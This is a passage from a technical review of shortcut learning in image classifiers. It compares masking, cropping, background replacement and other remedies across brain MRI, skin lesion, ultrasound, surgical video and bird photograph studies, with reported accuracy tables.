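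Their suggested explanation is a shift in measured brain volume. Despite identical preprocessing, the number of voxels left after skull stripping differed systematically between the ADNI and Graz scans. The whole-head versions showed no such difference. A network that had learned the typical outline of a patient's brain in ADNI would then misjudge outlines in the Graz scans.

This explanation is plausible but incomplete. Accuracy on black-and-white whole heads at the middle threshold fell from 72.7% to 51.9%, about chance, even though no brain mask was involved. A fixed brightness threshold may separate the tissues differently on another scanner, which would also have damaged the black-and-white stripped versions. Similar voxel counts for whole heads also don't rule out a real difference in brain size, because those counts include the scalp and skull.

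### Artefact or real shrinkage

Tinauer and colleagues call the use of the outline shortcut learning. The case for this is that the outline is partly a product of the skull-stripping software, whose mistakes may depend on the diagnosis. *Efficient Brain Extraction of MRI Scans with Mild to Moderate Neuropathology* (2026) notes that stripping networks tend to be tuned to their training data. A tool trained mainly on healthy brains could therefore cut shrunken ones differently. Patients with dementia may also find it harder to lie still, and the resulting blur could move the edge. A network that used such errors would be detecting how the tool processes patients' scans, and the pattern could reverse with a different tool.

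Alzheimer's disease shrinks the brain, and an accurate outline would record that. An earlier study by Tinauer, Heber and colleagues (2022), *Interpretable brain disease classification and relevance-guided deep learning*, tested a simple statistical model that received only three measurements per person: the volumes of the whole brain, the grey matter and the ventricles. Its balanced accuracy was 82.0%, about the same as the best ordinary network on stripped scans. The software that measured these volumes did not use the networks' masks, so errors in those masks cannot explain the result. If the 2025 networks were mostly estimating volume, they were using a core feature, and "shortcut" is too strong a word.

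The Graz results fit a mixture of the two. The networks may have used real shrinkage but measured it through an outline whose position depends on the scanner and the software, which would shift all the Graz measurements by a similar amount. In that case, they would still tend to rank patients above controls in Graz and only need a new cut-off. An AUC calculated from the networks' scores would show this, because it depends only on ranking. However, the published AUCs match the average of the accuracies on patients and on controls, which suggests that the researchers calculated them from yes-or-no answers after applying the cut-off.

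An experiment that changed the brain and the mask independently could separate the explanations. Researchers would take scans of healthy people, simulate the shrinkage of Alzheimer's disease in copies of the scans, and outline every brain with several tools and by hand. The network would have learned real atrophy if its answers followed the simulated shrinkage whichever outline it received, and an artefact if they changed when only the outline changed. Sourget and colleagues tested the effect of changing only the mask when they enlarged the masks on eye photographs. In 2022, Tinauer and colleagues proposed something close to the shrinkage test, using simulated brains with adjustable shrinkage and tissue properties.

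### Skull-stripping as the removal of noise

Many researchers explain the benefit of skull-stripping more simply, as the removal of noise. Mashhadi and Marinescu (2025), in *A multi-modal graph-based framework for Alzheimer’s disease detection*, found that it raised balanced accuracy from 78.2% to 82.0% on MRI scans and from 82.0% to 85.8% on positron emission tomography (PET) scans, which show the distribution of a radioactive tracer. They attribute the gains to removing noise and irrelevant features. *Multi-Architecture Deep Learning for Early Alzheimer’s Detection in MRI* also describes tissue outside the brain as noise and strips it for that reason.

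A new cue and less noise would both raise accuracy on the same collection, so an increase can't show which explanation is right. Mashhadi and Marinescu's gains are also only slightly larger than the uncertainty they report for the two classifiers, 2.9 and 2.4 points. They tested the MRI-based parts of their system on two other collections, but didn't compare stripped and unstripped scans there.

Wen and colleagues' results count somewhat against noise removal as the main benefit. They warped each brain to a standard template and removed the scalp and skull with a single mask drawn on that template, so the mask's outline was the same for everyone. Balanced accuracy in validation was 0.86, compared with 0.85 for whole heads. If irrelevant tissue had been lowering the network's accuracy, removing it this way should have helped too.

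The comparison is confounded because Wen and colleagues changed the alignment method at the same time. Their whole-head network was also much better than Tinauer and colleagues', which left less room for improvement. Real shrinkage is still visible with a shared mask, since a shrunken brain leaves more dark fluid inside the mask.

### How masks and crops carry information

The general mechanism is easy to state. Let $x$ be a scan and $m(x)$ the mask that software computes from it, with 1 for voxels to keep and 0 for the rest. The network receives

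$$x' = m(x) \odot x ,$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying voxel by voxel. The black area of $x'$ reveals the shape of $m(x)$ almost exactly. Anything that influenced the mask, including the disease, the scanner and the errors of the tool, can therefore reach the network through that shape, even if the tissue inside contains no useful detail. A mask that is the same for everyone reveals nothing by its shape, but it fits each person less well. Wen and colleagues describe theirs as less accurate but more robust than masks drawn for each scan.

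*A Structured Review and Quantitative Profiling of Public Brain MRI Datasets* calls for the same skull-stripping tools, thresholds and quality checks whenever researchers combine datasets. This would prevent the choice of tool from revealing a scan's source. But a single tool could still respond differently to patients and controls, or to different scanners, as the offset in Graz illustrates.

Cropping can create a cue even without a mask. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024), in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation*, studied networks that outline objects instead of naming a diagnosis. One task was to outline damaged patches of skin in a public photograph collection. The patches were nearly always close to the centre, as happens when people photograph or crop around a region of interest.

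The rest of the shortcut came from the network's design. An image network computes its output for each pixel from a surrounding window, and near the border that window extends beyond the picture. The usual solution, zero-padding, fills the missing area with zeros. A band of zeros therefore indicates that a pixel is near the border, and in training such pixels were almost always healthy skin. The network could learn to label everything near the border as healthy, whatever the image showed there.

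Lin and colleagues tested this by cutting each photograph into quarters and keeping one at random, so that damaged skin could appear anywhere. The original network's outlines became less accurate towards the border, and it missed nearly all the damaged skin at the edge. A network trained on the random quarters was about equally accurate across the image. Random cropping works because it breaks the link between position and label. Filling the border with reflected pixels would still leave a recognisable pattern there. Fewer than 15% of papers on outlining skin damage since 2014 had used random cropping.

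The researchers also studied the outlining of organs in pregnancy ultrasound images. The cue there was more familiar, namely text and measurement marks that staff had added to the training images. When the researchers digitally removed the marks and text from test images, overlap with the reference outlines fell from 77.0% to 70.9% for the fetal head and by two to five points for three other structures. Training on cleaned images made the outlines much more stable.

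### Guiding relevance towards the brain

If the mask's edge is the problem, one solution is to keep the mask out of the input. The 2022 study by Tinauer and colleagues did this with a relevance-guided network. Like ISNet, it receives the whole image and needs the mask only during training. The loss is

$$L = L_C - \sum_i M_i R_i ,$$

where $L_C$ is the classification loss, $R_i$ is the relevance of voxel $i$, and $M_i$ is 1 inside the brain and 0 outside. The total relevance is fixed, so increasing the share inside the brain reduces the share outside. The researchers accepted only networks with at least 90% of the relevance inside.

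The training data were 264 scans of 128 patients and 378 scans of 290 controls, all from one scanner in Graz. The table gives balanced accuracy for three ways of aligning the scans to the template.

| Alignment | Whole head | Skull-stripped | Relevance-guided |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.3% | 77.7% | 80.7% |
| Linear (no change of shape) | 74.3% | 79.5% | 86.2% |
| Non-linear (warped to fit) | 77.6% | 82.1% | 83.5% |

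Relevance guidance did best in every row of the table, and it changed the relevance maps as intended. Relevance was mostly in the scalp and skull for networks trained on whole heads, at the brain's surface for networks trained on stripped brains, and deep in the brain, beside the ventricles, for guided networks. Networks can therefore do well without the artificial edge that stripping creates, which weakens the case that stripping is necessary.

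The size of the improvement is less certain. The scores varied by three to six points between the five parts of the data, and the researchers chose and scored the networks on the same parts. All the scans came from one machine, so the study can't show whether guided networks would transfer better to another hospital than stripped ones. The maps are weak evidence too, because training acts directly on them and they leave out negative evidence.

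The deep regions may also contain a confounder. Tinauer and colleagues list wider ventricles, white matter damage and iron deposits as possible reasons for the relevance there, all of which could be related to the disease. They also mention gadolinium, a contrast agent that can build up in the brain. If patients had received more contrast-enhanced scans than controls, a network could identify them by the gadolinium rather than by signs of the disease. A whole-brain mask would not remove this cue.

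### Using only the hippocampus

A tighter restriction is to keep only the part of the brain where Alzheimer's disease is known to appear early. Wen and colleagues compared a network given the whole scan, including the skull, with one given only two 50 mm cubes, one around each hippocampus. They had aligned all the scans and used the same cube positions for everyone, so the cubes' borders carried no information about the size or shape of a person's hippocampus.

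Wen and colleagues had scans from about 470 people in ADNI for training and validation. They first used one scan per person, then added scans from later visits, which gave roughly four times as many scans of the same people. They tested the networks on 200 other people from ADNI and on two outside collections, the Australian AIBL and the American OASIS. The table gives balanced accuracy.

| Test set | Whole scan, one visit | Hippocampus, one visit | Whole scan, all visits | Hippocampus, all visits |
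|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADNI | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| AIBL | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.81 |
| OASIS | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.73 |

With one scan per person, restricting the input to the cubes improved the result on ADNI by seven points, but the gain disappeared when more scans were available. The cubes may therefore have helped mainly by removing parts of the scan that the network would otherwise have had to learn to ignore from few examples. A linear classifier using maps of grey-matter density, also trained on one scan per person, was as useful as a deep network, reaching 0.88 on both ADNI and AIBL.

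Most of the gain did not carry over to the other collections, where the hippocampus network was ahead by only one or two points after training on single visits. OASIS used different diagnostic criteria, which makes the low scores there hard to interpret. After training on all visits, the hippocampus network was five points worse than the whole-scan network on AIBL and five points better on OASIS. Alzheimer's disease affects many areas of the brain, so the worse result on AIBL may reflect a real loss of capability. However, AIBL included only 76 patients with the disease, and Wen and colleagues did not conclude that either approach was better.

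## Skin lesions and heart ultrasound: replacing the background

Researchers who mask lung and brain images usually fill the removed area with black. Those working on skin photographs, heart ultrasound and surgical video have instead tried random noise, pieces of other images and generated backgrounds. The choice of fill affects what a network learns and how well it later performs on unaltered images.

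### Melanoma classifiers that cannot see the lesion

Medical photographs of skin lesions (abnormal patches) can show doctors' ink marks, rulers, and bubbles in the gel spread under the lens. Some of these artefacts are related to the diagnosis. In a collection of 12,563 photographs described in *Global Saliency* (2019), ink marking the site of a biopsy appeared with 58% of melanomas, 48% of ordinary moles and 74% of basal cell carcinomas, a common skin cancer. Ink alone would separate melanomas from moles with an AUC of only 0.55, and carcinomas from moles with 0.63. Networks can still react strongly to artefacts. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022) cites an experiment in which adding a black frame to an image often changed a model's prediction considerably.

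In *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019) hid the lesion itself. They used 2,594 close-up images from the ISIC Archive, a large public collection, and 872 from the Atlas of Dermoscopy, a teaching collection. They first blacked out only the area inside the lesion's outline, then covered the lesion with a box to hide the outline, and finally used a square covering about 70% of the image to hide the lesion's size. They trained and tested each network on the same version of the images.

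Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated the experiment with a neutral background. They replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of the training images, in both training and testing. The table gives AUCs for networks trained on ISIC images.

| What hides the lesion | ISIC, real background | Atlas, real background | ISIC, neutral background | Atlas, neutral background |
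|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.863 | 0.835 | 0.815 | 0.771 |
| Black fill along the outline | 0.773 | 0.723 | 0.727 | 0.690 |
| Box | 0.771 | 0.713 | 0.670 | 0.672 |
| Large square | 0.711 | 0.715 | 0.598 | 0.641 |

With the large square in place, the AUC on ISIC images was still 0.711. In an earlier benchmark, 157 German dermatologists had an AUC of 0.67 on 100 images with the lesions visible. The comparison is loose because the images were different.

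The neutral-background columns help to explain the result. When the lesion is blacked out and every image has the same background, little remains except the shape, size and position of the black area, yet the AUC was 0.727. This is close to the silhouette test that would settle whether lung outlines are a shortcut. An irregular outline is a real sign of melanoma. Size is too, but the images have no common scale, and position mostly reflects how someone took the photograph. Even the large square showed where the lesion was and whether it was unusually big, because the square was centred on the lesion and grew when the lesion didn't fit. The rest of the 0.711 must come from the surrounding skin and the artefacts.

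Neutralising the background around a visible lesion lowered the score by 4.8 points on ISIC and 6.4 points on the Atlas. If the background had contained only cues specific to ISIC, removing it should not have lowered the score on the Atlas. The two collections may share some shortcuts, or the skin around a lesion may contain useful information. The Atlas also had no hand-drawn lesion outlines, so a network had to draw them, and its errors would lower the score.

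Bissoto and colleagues then labelled seven kinds of artefact by hand, including rulers, ink, hair and the adhesive patches on some patients' skin. None had more than a modest correlation with malignancy. Either the networks combine many weak cues, or they use differences in equipment and procedure that people cannot see. The researchers think the second explanation is more likely.

### Covering a cue that people have already found

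The mildest restriction removes one known cue and leaves everything else. Physics World's *Deep learning for disease diagnosis confounded by image labels* describes a study in which Paul Yi and colleagues used 40,561 X-rays of the arm, hand and shoulder. The task was to tell normal images from abnormal ones. The cue was the label that radiographers place on an X-ray to show left or right, or who took it.

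A network trained on the original images had an AUC of 0.844. A second network, trained with black boxes over the labels in the images, had 0.857, and a third that received only the labels had 0.638. The labels therefore contained some information about the diagnosis, but covering them slightly improved the result. A radiologist inspected 500 relevance maps and found that the first network emphasised the labels in 89% of them, while the second emphasised anatomy in 91%. As with masked lungs, the maps are weaker evidence than the AUCs.

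This method keeps all the anatomy and needs only the location of the label. It works only if people have already found the cue, and it does not remove differences between machines. The article gives no results from another hospital, so the method's benefit elsewhere is unknown.

Covering an object with a black box still shows that something was there. *Analysis and mitigation of equipment-induced shortcuts in AI models for laparoscopic cholecystectomy* (Protserov, Repalo and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that Nauta and colleagues used on skin images. In the ISIC data, colour calibration charts appeared only beside benign lesions. Nauta and colleagues painted over the charts with benign skin, which leaves no box for a network to recognise.

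### NoiseCrop: changing only the test images

Bissoto, Barata and colleagues (2022), in *Artifact-based Domain Generalization of Skin Lesion Models*, altered the images given to a trained model and left the training images unchanged. Their procedure, NoiseCrop, finds the lesion, draws a convex boundary around it and fills the rest of the image with random coloured noise. It then enlarges the lesion as far as the frame allows without distorting it, so that the model cannot use the lesion's size as a clue. The outline can be rough, but the lesion has to contain enough evidence for a diagnosis on its own.

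To test this, they divided the images into what they call trap sets, in which artefacts predicted one diagnosis in training and the opposite one in testing. The correlation between rulers and melanoma was about 0.14 in a random division. In the strongest trap set, it was 0.35 in training and −0.34 in testing, and six other artefacts varied alongside the rulers.

An ordinary ResNet-50 scored an AUC of 0.58 on the strongest trap. With NoiseCrop, the same network exceeded 0.72 without retraining. The network had evidently learned a lot about lesions but relied on the artefacts when they were visible. This does not contradict LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof, because a correlation of 0.35 leaves many exceptions to the cue, and this network had been pretrained.

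Changing the training also helped. The researchers sorted the images into more than 90 groups by diagnosis and combination of artefacts, then trained with GroupDRO, a method that concentrates on the group with the highest loss. GroupDRO scored 0.68 alone and 0.74 with NoiseCrop.

The results on four outside collections were much less encouraging. GroupDRO with NoiseCrop consistently improved performance on only one, a set of 531 ordinary clinical photographs, and scored lower on the other three. GroupDRO alone did better than the ordinary network on a second collection, and on a third when the training data were heavily biased.

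Bissoto and colleagues suspect that the ordinary model was benefiting from other shortcuts in the outside images, which NoiseCrop removed. They doubt that the unfamiliar noise was responsible, because NoiseCrop worked so well on the trap sets. But that success does not rule out harm from the noise, because removing misleading artefacts from a trap set brings a large benefit that could easily outweigh it. When the researchers weakened the trap, NoiseCrop lowered performance, which could be due to either the noise itself or the loss of shortcuts.

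NoiseCrop also keeps whatever lies on top of the lesion, which often includes hair, gel bubbles and ruler markings. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* notes that these are difficult to remove when they overlap the lesion.

### BackMix: teaching a network that the background is uninformative

A heart ultrasound image is a wedge-shaped picture on a black background. The machine or its operator adds text and measurements around the wedge, sometimes including the name of the view. In *BackMix*, Bransby, Beqiri and colleagues (2024) trained a ResNet-18 to recognise four standard views of the heart, a task for which this text is an obvious shortcut.

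BackMix cuts the wedge out of one training image and places it on the background of another, chosen at random. If $x_i$ is the first image, $x_j$ the second, and $M$ a mask with 1 inside the wedge and 0 outside, the new image is

$$x' = M_i \odot x_i + (1-M_i)\odot(1-M_j)\odot x_j .$$

The label is still that of image $i$. The factor $(1-M_j)$ removes the second heart, leaving black where it was.

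In the mixed images, the background is unrelated to the label. A network that relies on the text "four-chamber view" will do about as well as chance, and its errors raise the loss, so training teaches it to ignore the text. Blanking the background removes the text without training the network to ignore it, so ordinary images are later unfamiliar inputs, as whole X-rays were for Bassi and colleagues' early-masking model. BackMix trains the network on realistic backgrounds, so it needs no mask after training.

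The training set contained 14,569 images from a hospital in Boston. The in-distribution test used 1,815 more from the same source, and the out-of-distribution test used 2,565 images of healthy volunteers from a study at 18 sites in 15 countries. The table gives accuracy.

| Background during training | Boston | Other sites |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.7% | 88.7% |
| Black | 96.2% | 89.8% |
| Random noise | 95.5% | 89.3% |
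| Original pixels, shuffled | 96.6% | 89.9% |
| From another image (BackMix) | 96.9% | 92.4% |

BackMix lowered the score by 0.8 points in Boston and raised it by 3.7 on the outside test. The 95% margin on the outside test is about ±1.2 points, so BackMix's gain is well outside it, while the small gains from black and noise backgrounds are doubtful. Bransby and colleagues attribute the weaker results for black and noise to how those images differ from real ones. Black backgrounds reduced performance far less here than on X-rays, probably because an ultrasound background is mostly black already.

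BackMix also works with few masks. When only some of the training images had masks, the researchers mixed those and left the others unchanged:

- with masks for half of the images, accuracy at the other sites was 91.7%;
- with 20%, it was 91.2%;
- with 5%, or about 730 images, it was 90.8%;
- with 1%, or about 150 images, it was 90.3%.

Giving the mixed images more weight in the loss raised accuracy to 91.4% when 5% of the images had masks. The smallest differences mean little, since accuracy varied by about half a point depending on which 5% had masks. But even 150 masks seem to have recovered over 40% of the full gain.

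The method assumes that the background is useless for the task. This is nearly true of ultrasound, where there is no anatomy outside the wedge. The assumption would be riskier for skin, or for a chest X-ray in which fluid lies just outside the lung mask. BackMix leaves cues inside the wedge unchanged, such as the texture typical of one manufacturer's machines.

### MaskMedPaint: generating a new background

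BackMix can use only backgrounds that already exist in the training set. Jin, Gerych and Ghassemi (2024), in *MaskMedPaint*, generated new ones with Stable Diffusion, a model that produces images from text. They adjusted the model first on the labelled training images, then on about 100 unlabelled images from the place where the classifier would be used, with the region of interest removed. The model then repainted the background of each training image in the style of those unlabelled images, while a mask kept the lesion or the lungs unchanged. They trained the classifier on both the original and repainted images.

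In the skin experiment's training set, the presence of a ruler was fully confounded with the diagnosis. All 228 malignant lesions had a ruler beside them, and none of the 811 benign ones did. The test set had 70 images of each combination of diagnosis and ruler presence. The last column of the table is the average of the other two, which is the accuracy when rulers are unrelated to the diagnosis.

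| Training images | Rulers as in training | Rulers reversed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.930 | 0.146 | 0.538 |
| Lesion only | 0.671 | 0.385 | 0.528 |
| Original and repainted (MaskMedPaint) | 0.746 | 0.344 | 0.545 |
| Larger set with all four combinations | 0.628 | 0.742 | 0.685 |

Masking and repainting both reduced reliance on the ruler, with no clear difference between them. When the rulers were reversed, the networks trained with either method still scored below 0.5, the score expected from guessing, so the shortcut was still influencing their answers. Their average scores hardly differed from those of the original model, so weakening the shortcut did not make them noticeably better at recognising melanoma. The network in the last row, which was trained with real examples of the missing combinations, did better, although it also had more images in total.

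Repainting added a ruler to only 39.3% of the benign images and removed the ruler from only 46.9% of the malignant ones. The classifier also continued to train on the original images, in which the presence or absence of a ruler always matched the label.

Jin and colleagues also trained on X-rays from one American hospital and tested on another's. Repainting raised the average AUC at the second hospital from 0.490 to 0.546, which is still barely better than chance, and lowered it at the first from 0.714 to 0.706. Masking did worse than the original model at both hospitals, with 0.459 at the second and 0.651 at the first.

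The method assumes that the main spurious features lie outside the protected region. It also needs a reasonable sample of images from the new setting, because the generator tended to memorise them when it had only 10 to 20. In a test on bird photographs, 2,500 generated images helped about as much as 100 real ones from the missing groups, and the researchers recommend collecting real images where possible.

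### Equipment that lies across the region of interest

In surgical video, the spurious object often covers the anatomy, so a mask cannot separate them. Protserov and colleagues studied networks that mark where it is safe or dangerous to cut during keyhole gallbladder removal. Their 2,627 labelled images came from 289 operations at 136 institutions. Experienced surgeons keep their instruments in areas where it is safe to cut and point the camera's light there. A network can therefore learn to mark any area near an instrument as safe, which would be most harmful when a less experienced surgeon puts the instrument in the wrong place.

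Every part of the dataset has this bias, so accuracy on held-out images cannot reveal it. Protserov and colleagues instead searched 23 short video segments for pairs of frames in which the instruments had moved but the tissue had not. They measured how well the network's predictions for the two frames overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average was 0.873 overall and 0.668 in the worst video.

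Their remedy resembles BackMix in reverse, since it randomises the position of the cue and leaves the background alone. They cut out 215 pictures of instruments and pasted them at random places in the training images. With two per image, average overlap rose to 0.908 and the worst video's to 0.765. With two instrument-shaped black patches instead, the average was only 0.879. Hiding part of the tissue was therefore not enough, and the training images had to include realistic instruments in unhelpful places. The paper reports an improvement in 19 of the 23 videos but later mentions six failures, so the exact number of videos that improved is unclear.

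They treated lighting the same way, by adding bright spots at random to the training images. This reduced the share of pixels marked dangerous that switched to safe when extra light fell on the area marked safe, from 5% to 1.5%. This is weaker evidence than the result for instruments, because the test used the same kind of artificial light as the training, whereas the instruments in the test videos really moved. Accuracy on the labelled images stayed about the same. The researchers had no recordings of less experienced surgeons, so the benefit for them is still a prediction.

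### Methods that need no region

All these methods require someone to specify where the evidence is. Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, use a small set of clean examples instead. They train a teacher network on those examples and a student network on the large biased set, penalising the student when its predictions differ from the teacher's. The penalty applies to the final output and to provisional predictions that small classifiers make at several depths of the network.

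The researchers planted cues in 1,120 skin images so that each cue matched the diagnosis perfectly. One cue was faint noise across the whole image, which no mask could remove. On clean test images, the AUC was 0.498 for an ordinary network trained with the noise, 0.767 for the student network, and 0.811 for a network trained only on clean data. On a different skin collection, the student scored 0.727 and the ordinary network 0.645, though that test had only 138 images. Students trained to match only the teacher's final output did much worse.

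The comparison favours the student, because the ordinary network had no clean examples. The main experiments set aside 20% of the data for the teacher, but 56 skin images were enough to reduce the bias substantially. The teacher's images do need to be clean. In a chest X-ray experiment, performance dropped noticeably when the noise, or a square in a fixed position, appeared in just 5% of the teacher's positive examples. Choosing clean images still requires some idea of what the shortcuts are, and all the cues in these experiments were artificial.

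Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared methods that separate the cue from the diagnosis inside the network. Most of them split the network's internal summary of an image into two parts, $z_1$ for the diagnosis and $z_2$ for the confounder, and minimise

$$L = L_C + \lambda D(z_1, z_2),$$

where $L_C$ is the classification loss for both and $D$ measures how strongly the two parts depend on each other. This needs no mask, but every training image needs a label for the confounder.

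One experiment trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs, using images in which the patient's sex matched the diagnosis 95% of the time. When the test set reversed that relationship, the ordinary network's AUC was 0.46, while the best separation methods reached 0.85. Repeating the rarer combinations of sex and diagnosis during training, so that sex no longer predicted the diagnosis, gave 0.84 and took two minutes, compared with 52 for one of the two best methods. Separation added more in a test on retinal scans with an artificial cue, where repetition alone gave 0.90 and repetition with separation gave 0.98.

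The gains depended on the strength of the false correlation. For handwritten digits confounded by stroke thickness, no method helped much until the cue matched the label in more than 85% of cases. Improvements appeared at around 90% on the retinal scans, but several methods already helped at 70% to 85% on the chest X-rays, so there is no universal threshold. Repetition also requires some examples where the cue and label disagree, and fully confounded collections like the early merged COVID-19 datasets have none.

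## Photographs with few examples per class: masking before or inside the network

With one to five labelled pictures per class, there may be no examples that contradict a misleading background, so repeating such examples is seldom possible. Work on such small sets, known as few-shot learning, usually starts with a network that has learned to recognise other classes from many labelled photographs. The network converts each picture into a list of numbers, and a new picture gets the label of the class whose examples it most resembles. Backgrounds can cause errors at both steps, by influencing which features the network learns from the old classes and by making pictures of different new classes look alike.

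### Full and cropped pictures

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning*, measured the two effects separately. They hand-cropped each picture in part of miniImageNet, a standard collection of small photographs, to a tight box around the object. They trained on 100 pictures from each of 27 classes and tested on 40 from each of 20 others. Each test task used five of those 20 classes, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

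They used a cosine classifier, which is trained on the old classes in the ordinary way, and a prototypical network, which is trained on simulated few-shot tasks. The table gives accuracy with one and with five labelled examples per class. "Mixed" training randomly used either the full or the cropped version of each picture.

| Network | Training pictures | Full test pictures, 1 example | Full, 5 examples | Cropped test pictures, 1 example | Cropped, 5 examples |
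|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine classifier | Full | 45.3% | 62.7% | 49.0% | 66.8% |
| Cosine classifier | Cropped | 44.8% | 60.9% | 52.2% | 68.7% |
| Cosine classifier | Mixed | 46.0% | 62.9% | 51.9% | 69.0% |
| Prototypical network | Full | 40.6% | 52.7% | 44.2% | 56.8% |
| Prototypical network | Cropped | 40.3% | 53.3% | 46.9% | 61.2% |
| Prototypical network | Mixed | 45.3% | 59.2% | 50.7% | 65.0% |

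Cropping the test pictures raised accuracy in every row, by about four to eight points. In ordinary classification, backgrounds often help because the same classes appear in training and testing. Here the test classes were new and had new backgrounds, so what the network had learned about the old backgrounds no longer applied. But cropping also makes the object larger in the frame, which may explain some of the gain.

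Cropping the training pictures added another two to four points when the test pictures were cropped too. On full test pictures it made little difference on average, but results for some classes were much worse. The cosine classifier trained on crops was 12 points worse at recognising malamutes in full pictures than the one trained on full pictures, and about 10 points worse for golden retrievers and dalmatians. The classes with the largest drops had small objects in complicated scenes, which the network had never seen in training. Mixed training avoided most of these drops. For the prototypical network, it worked better than training on either kind of picture alone, even when tested on full pictures.

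Hand-cropping a large collection is impractical, so Luo and colleagues developed COSOC, which finds likely objects without outlines or boxes. It first trains a network to match different crops of the same picture. It then takes 30 random crops of each training picture and groups similar crops within each class. It discards any group that appears in fewer than half of the class's pictures and treats the rest as objects. At test time, it compares several crops of each picture and gives more weight to content that the labelled examples share.

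On the full miniImageNet dataset, COSOC scored 69.3% with one example per class and 85.2% with five. A cosine classifier that also used several crops per picture scored 64.4% and 82.7%. Replacing COSOC's test-time search with hand-made crops gave 72.7% and 87.4%, so the automatic search achieved more than half of the possible gain. But the search can only find what the pictures of a class have in common, so if most pictures of a waterbird show water, the water would meet its criterion too.

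### Masking the photograph or the features

About 30 pictures per class are enough to train a classifier directly, but backgrounds remain a strong cue. In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) trained models on 5,994 photographs of 200 bird species. They tested them on 5,794 ordinary photographs and on the Waterbirds images, which show birds from the same collection against landscapes from another. The models had to name the species, which is much harder than separating waterbirds from landbirds.

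They trained a segmentation network on the collection's bird outlines and used its masks in two ways. Let $x$ be the photograph and $m$ the mask, with 1 for the bird and 0 for the background. The main body of the classifier, $h$, turns the photograph into a coarse grid of features, and the final step, $g$, averages the grid and scores each species. Early masking computes

$$y = g\big(h(x \odot m)\big),$$

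and late masking computes

$$y = g\big(h(x) \odot m'\big),$$

where $m'$ is the mask shrunk to the size of the grid.

Late masking lets background information through because earlier layers have already mixed information from different parts of the image. The same mixing made GAIN's relevance maps unreliable. In every layer of a Vision Transformer (ViT), each patch of the image can draw information from all the others. By the last layer, a cell over the bird's wing may contain information about the lake behind it, and the mask keeps that cell. A convolutional network spreads information more gradually, because each layer combines only nearby areas, but by the later layers each cell draws on a large area of the image.

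Aniraj and colleagues compared a pretrained ViT-B with a pretrained ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network of similar size. They either froze the body and trained only the final layer, or fine-tuned the whole network.

| Network | Masking | Frozen, ordinary backgrounds | Frozen, swapped backgrounds | Fine-tuned, ordinary backgrounds | Fine-tuned, swapped backgrounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | None | 89.2% | 76.6% | 89.4% | 68.4% |
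| ViT-B | Late | 88.6% | 76.6% | 90.7% | 74.8% |
| ViT-B | Early | 90.1% | 86.9% | 91.4% | 88.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | None | 88.0% | 66.0% | 89.6% | 76.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Late | 87.7% | 78.0% | 88.8% | 78.4% |
| ConvNeXt-B | Early | 85.7% | 80.1% | 90.3% | 87.0% |

When the backgrounds were swapped, the fine-tuned ViT-B lost 21 points without masking, 16 with late masking and less than 3 with early masking. On ordinary photographs, the three versions scored within two points of each other, so an in-distribution test would hardly have distinguished them.

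Fine-tuning also made the unmasked ViT-B more dependent on backgrounds. Its accuracy stayed about the same on ordinary photographs but fell from 76.6% to 68.4% on photographs with swapped backgrounds. The ConvNeXt-B improved on both tests, so fine-tuning does not always have this effect, but the ViT-B result shows that adapting a good pretrained network to a small dataset can teach it a shortcut.

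Accuracy on swapped backgrounds was higher when the mask was applied earlier, which supports the explanation that information leaks between cells. The fine-tuned ConvNeXt-B scored 78.4% with the mask after the last stage of the network, 80.0% with the mask one stage earlier, and 87.0% with the mask on the photograph itself. A smaller ConvNeXt scored 77.2%, 81.2% and 88.0% with the mask in the same three positions.

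Late masking also leaks more or less background information depending on what the final layer receives. The ViT-B in the table combined the average of its patches with a class token, an extra summary that draws on the whole image. When Aniraj and colleagues used only the patches, late masking reached 84.5% on swapped backgrounds and early masking reached 89.2%. Early masking's lead fell from 14 points to 5.

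### A cost that fine-tuning removed

Early masking lowered the frozen ConvNeXt-B's accuracy on ordinary photographs from 88.0% to 85.7%, but raised it on swapped ones from 66.0% to 80.1%. The loss may have occurred because the mask removes the bird's habitat, which is evidence of its species. Alternatively, the network's body had learned from ordinary photographs, so it may have produced poorer features for a bird surrounded by black.

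The fine-tuned results favour the second reason. Once the whole network could adapt to masked pictures, early masking scored 90.3% on ordinary photographs, compared with 89.6% without a mask. The habitat was still missing, so its absence can't have reduced accuracy much. Another test also showed that the frozen ConvNeXt-B was sensitive to black surroundings. Its accuracy fell from 88.0% to 77.5% when it was trained on whole photographs and tested on masked ones, while the frozen ViT-B lost only 1.5 points. A project that lacks the data or computing power to fine-tune a network may therefore lose accuracy from early masking for reasons that have little to do with lost information.

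The bird experiments suit masking unusually well. A bird's outline is a legitimate clue to its species, whereas the outline of a brain mask partly reflects the software. The collection also came with outlines for training the segmentation network, but few small projects have an outline for every training picture. The network's masks remained accurate after the swap, with an overlap of 0.92 compared with 0.96 on ordinary photographs.

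### A network that selects its own region

Finding the region may require context. A brown patch could be a wing or part of a log, and the surroundings help show which. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses two networks. The first uses the whole image to select a region, and the second classifies the image from that region alone. The method is called iFAM, for Inherently Faithful Attention Maps.

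The first network, the selector, assigns each patch to the background or to one of several object parts, such as a bird's head or wing. It learns without outlines, using the class labels and additional losses that encourage each part to be consistent across pictures and different from the other parts. iFAM then merges the parts into a single mask, with $s_i = 1$ if patch $i$ belongs to the object and 0 otherwise.

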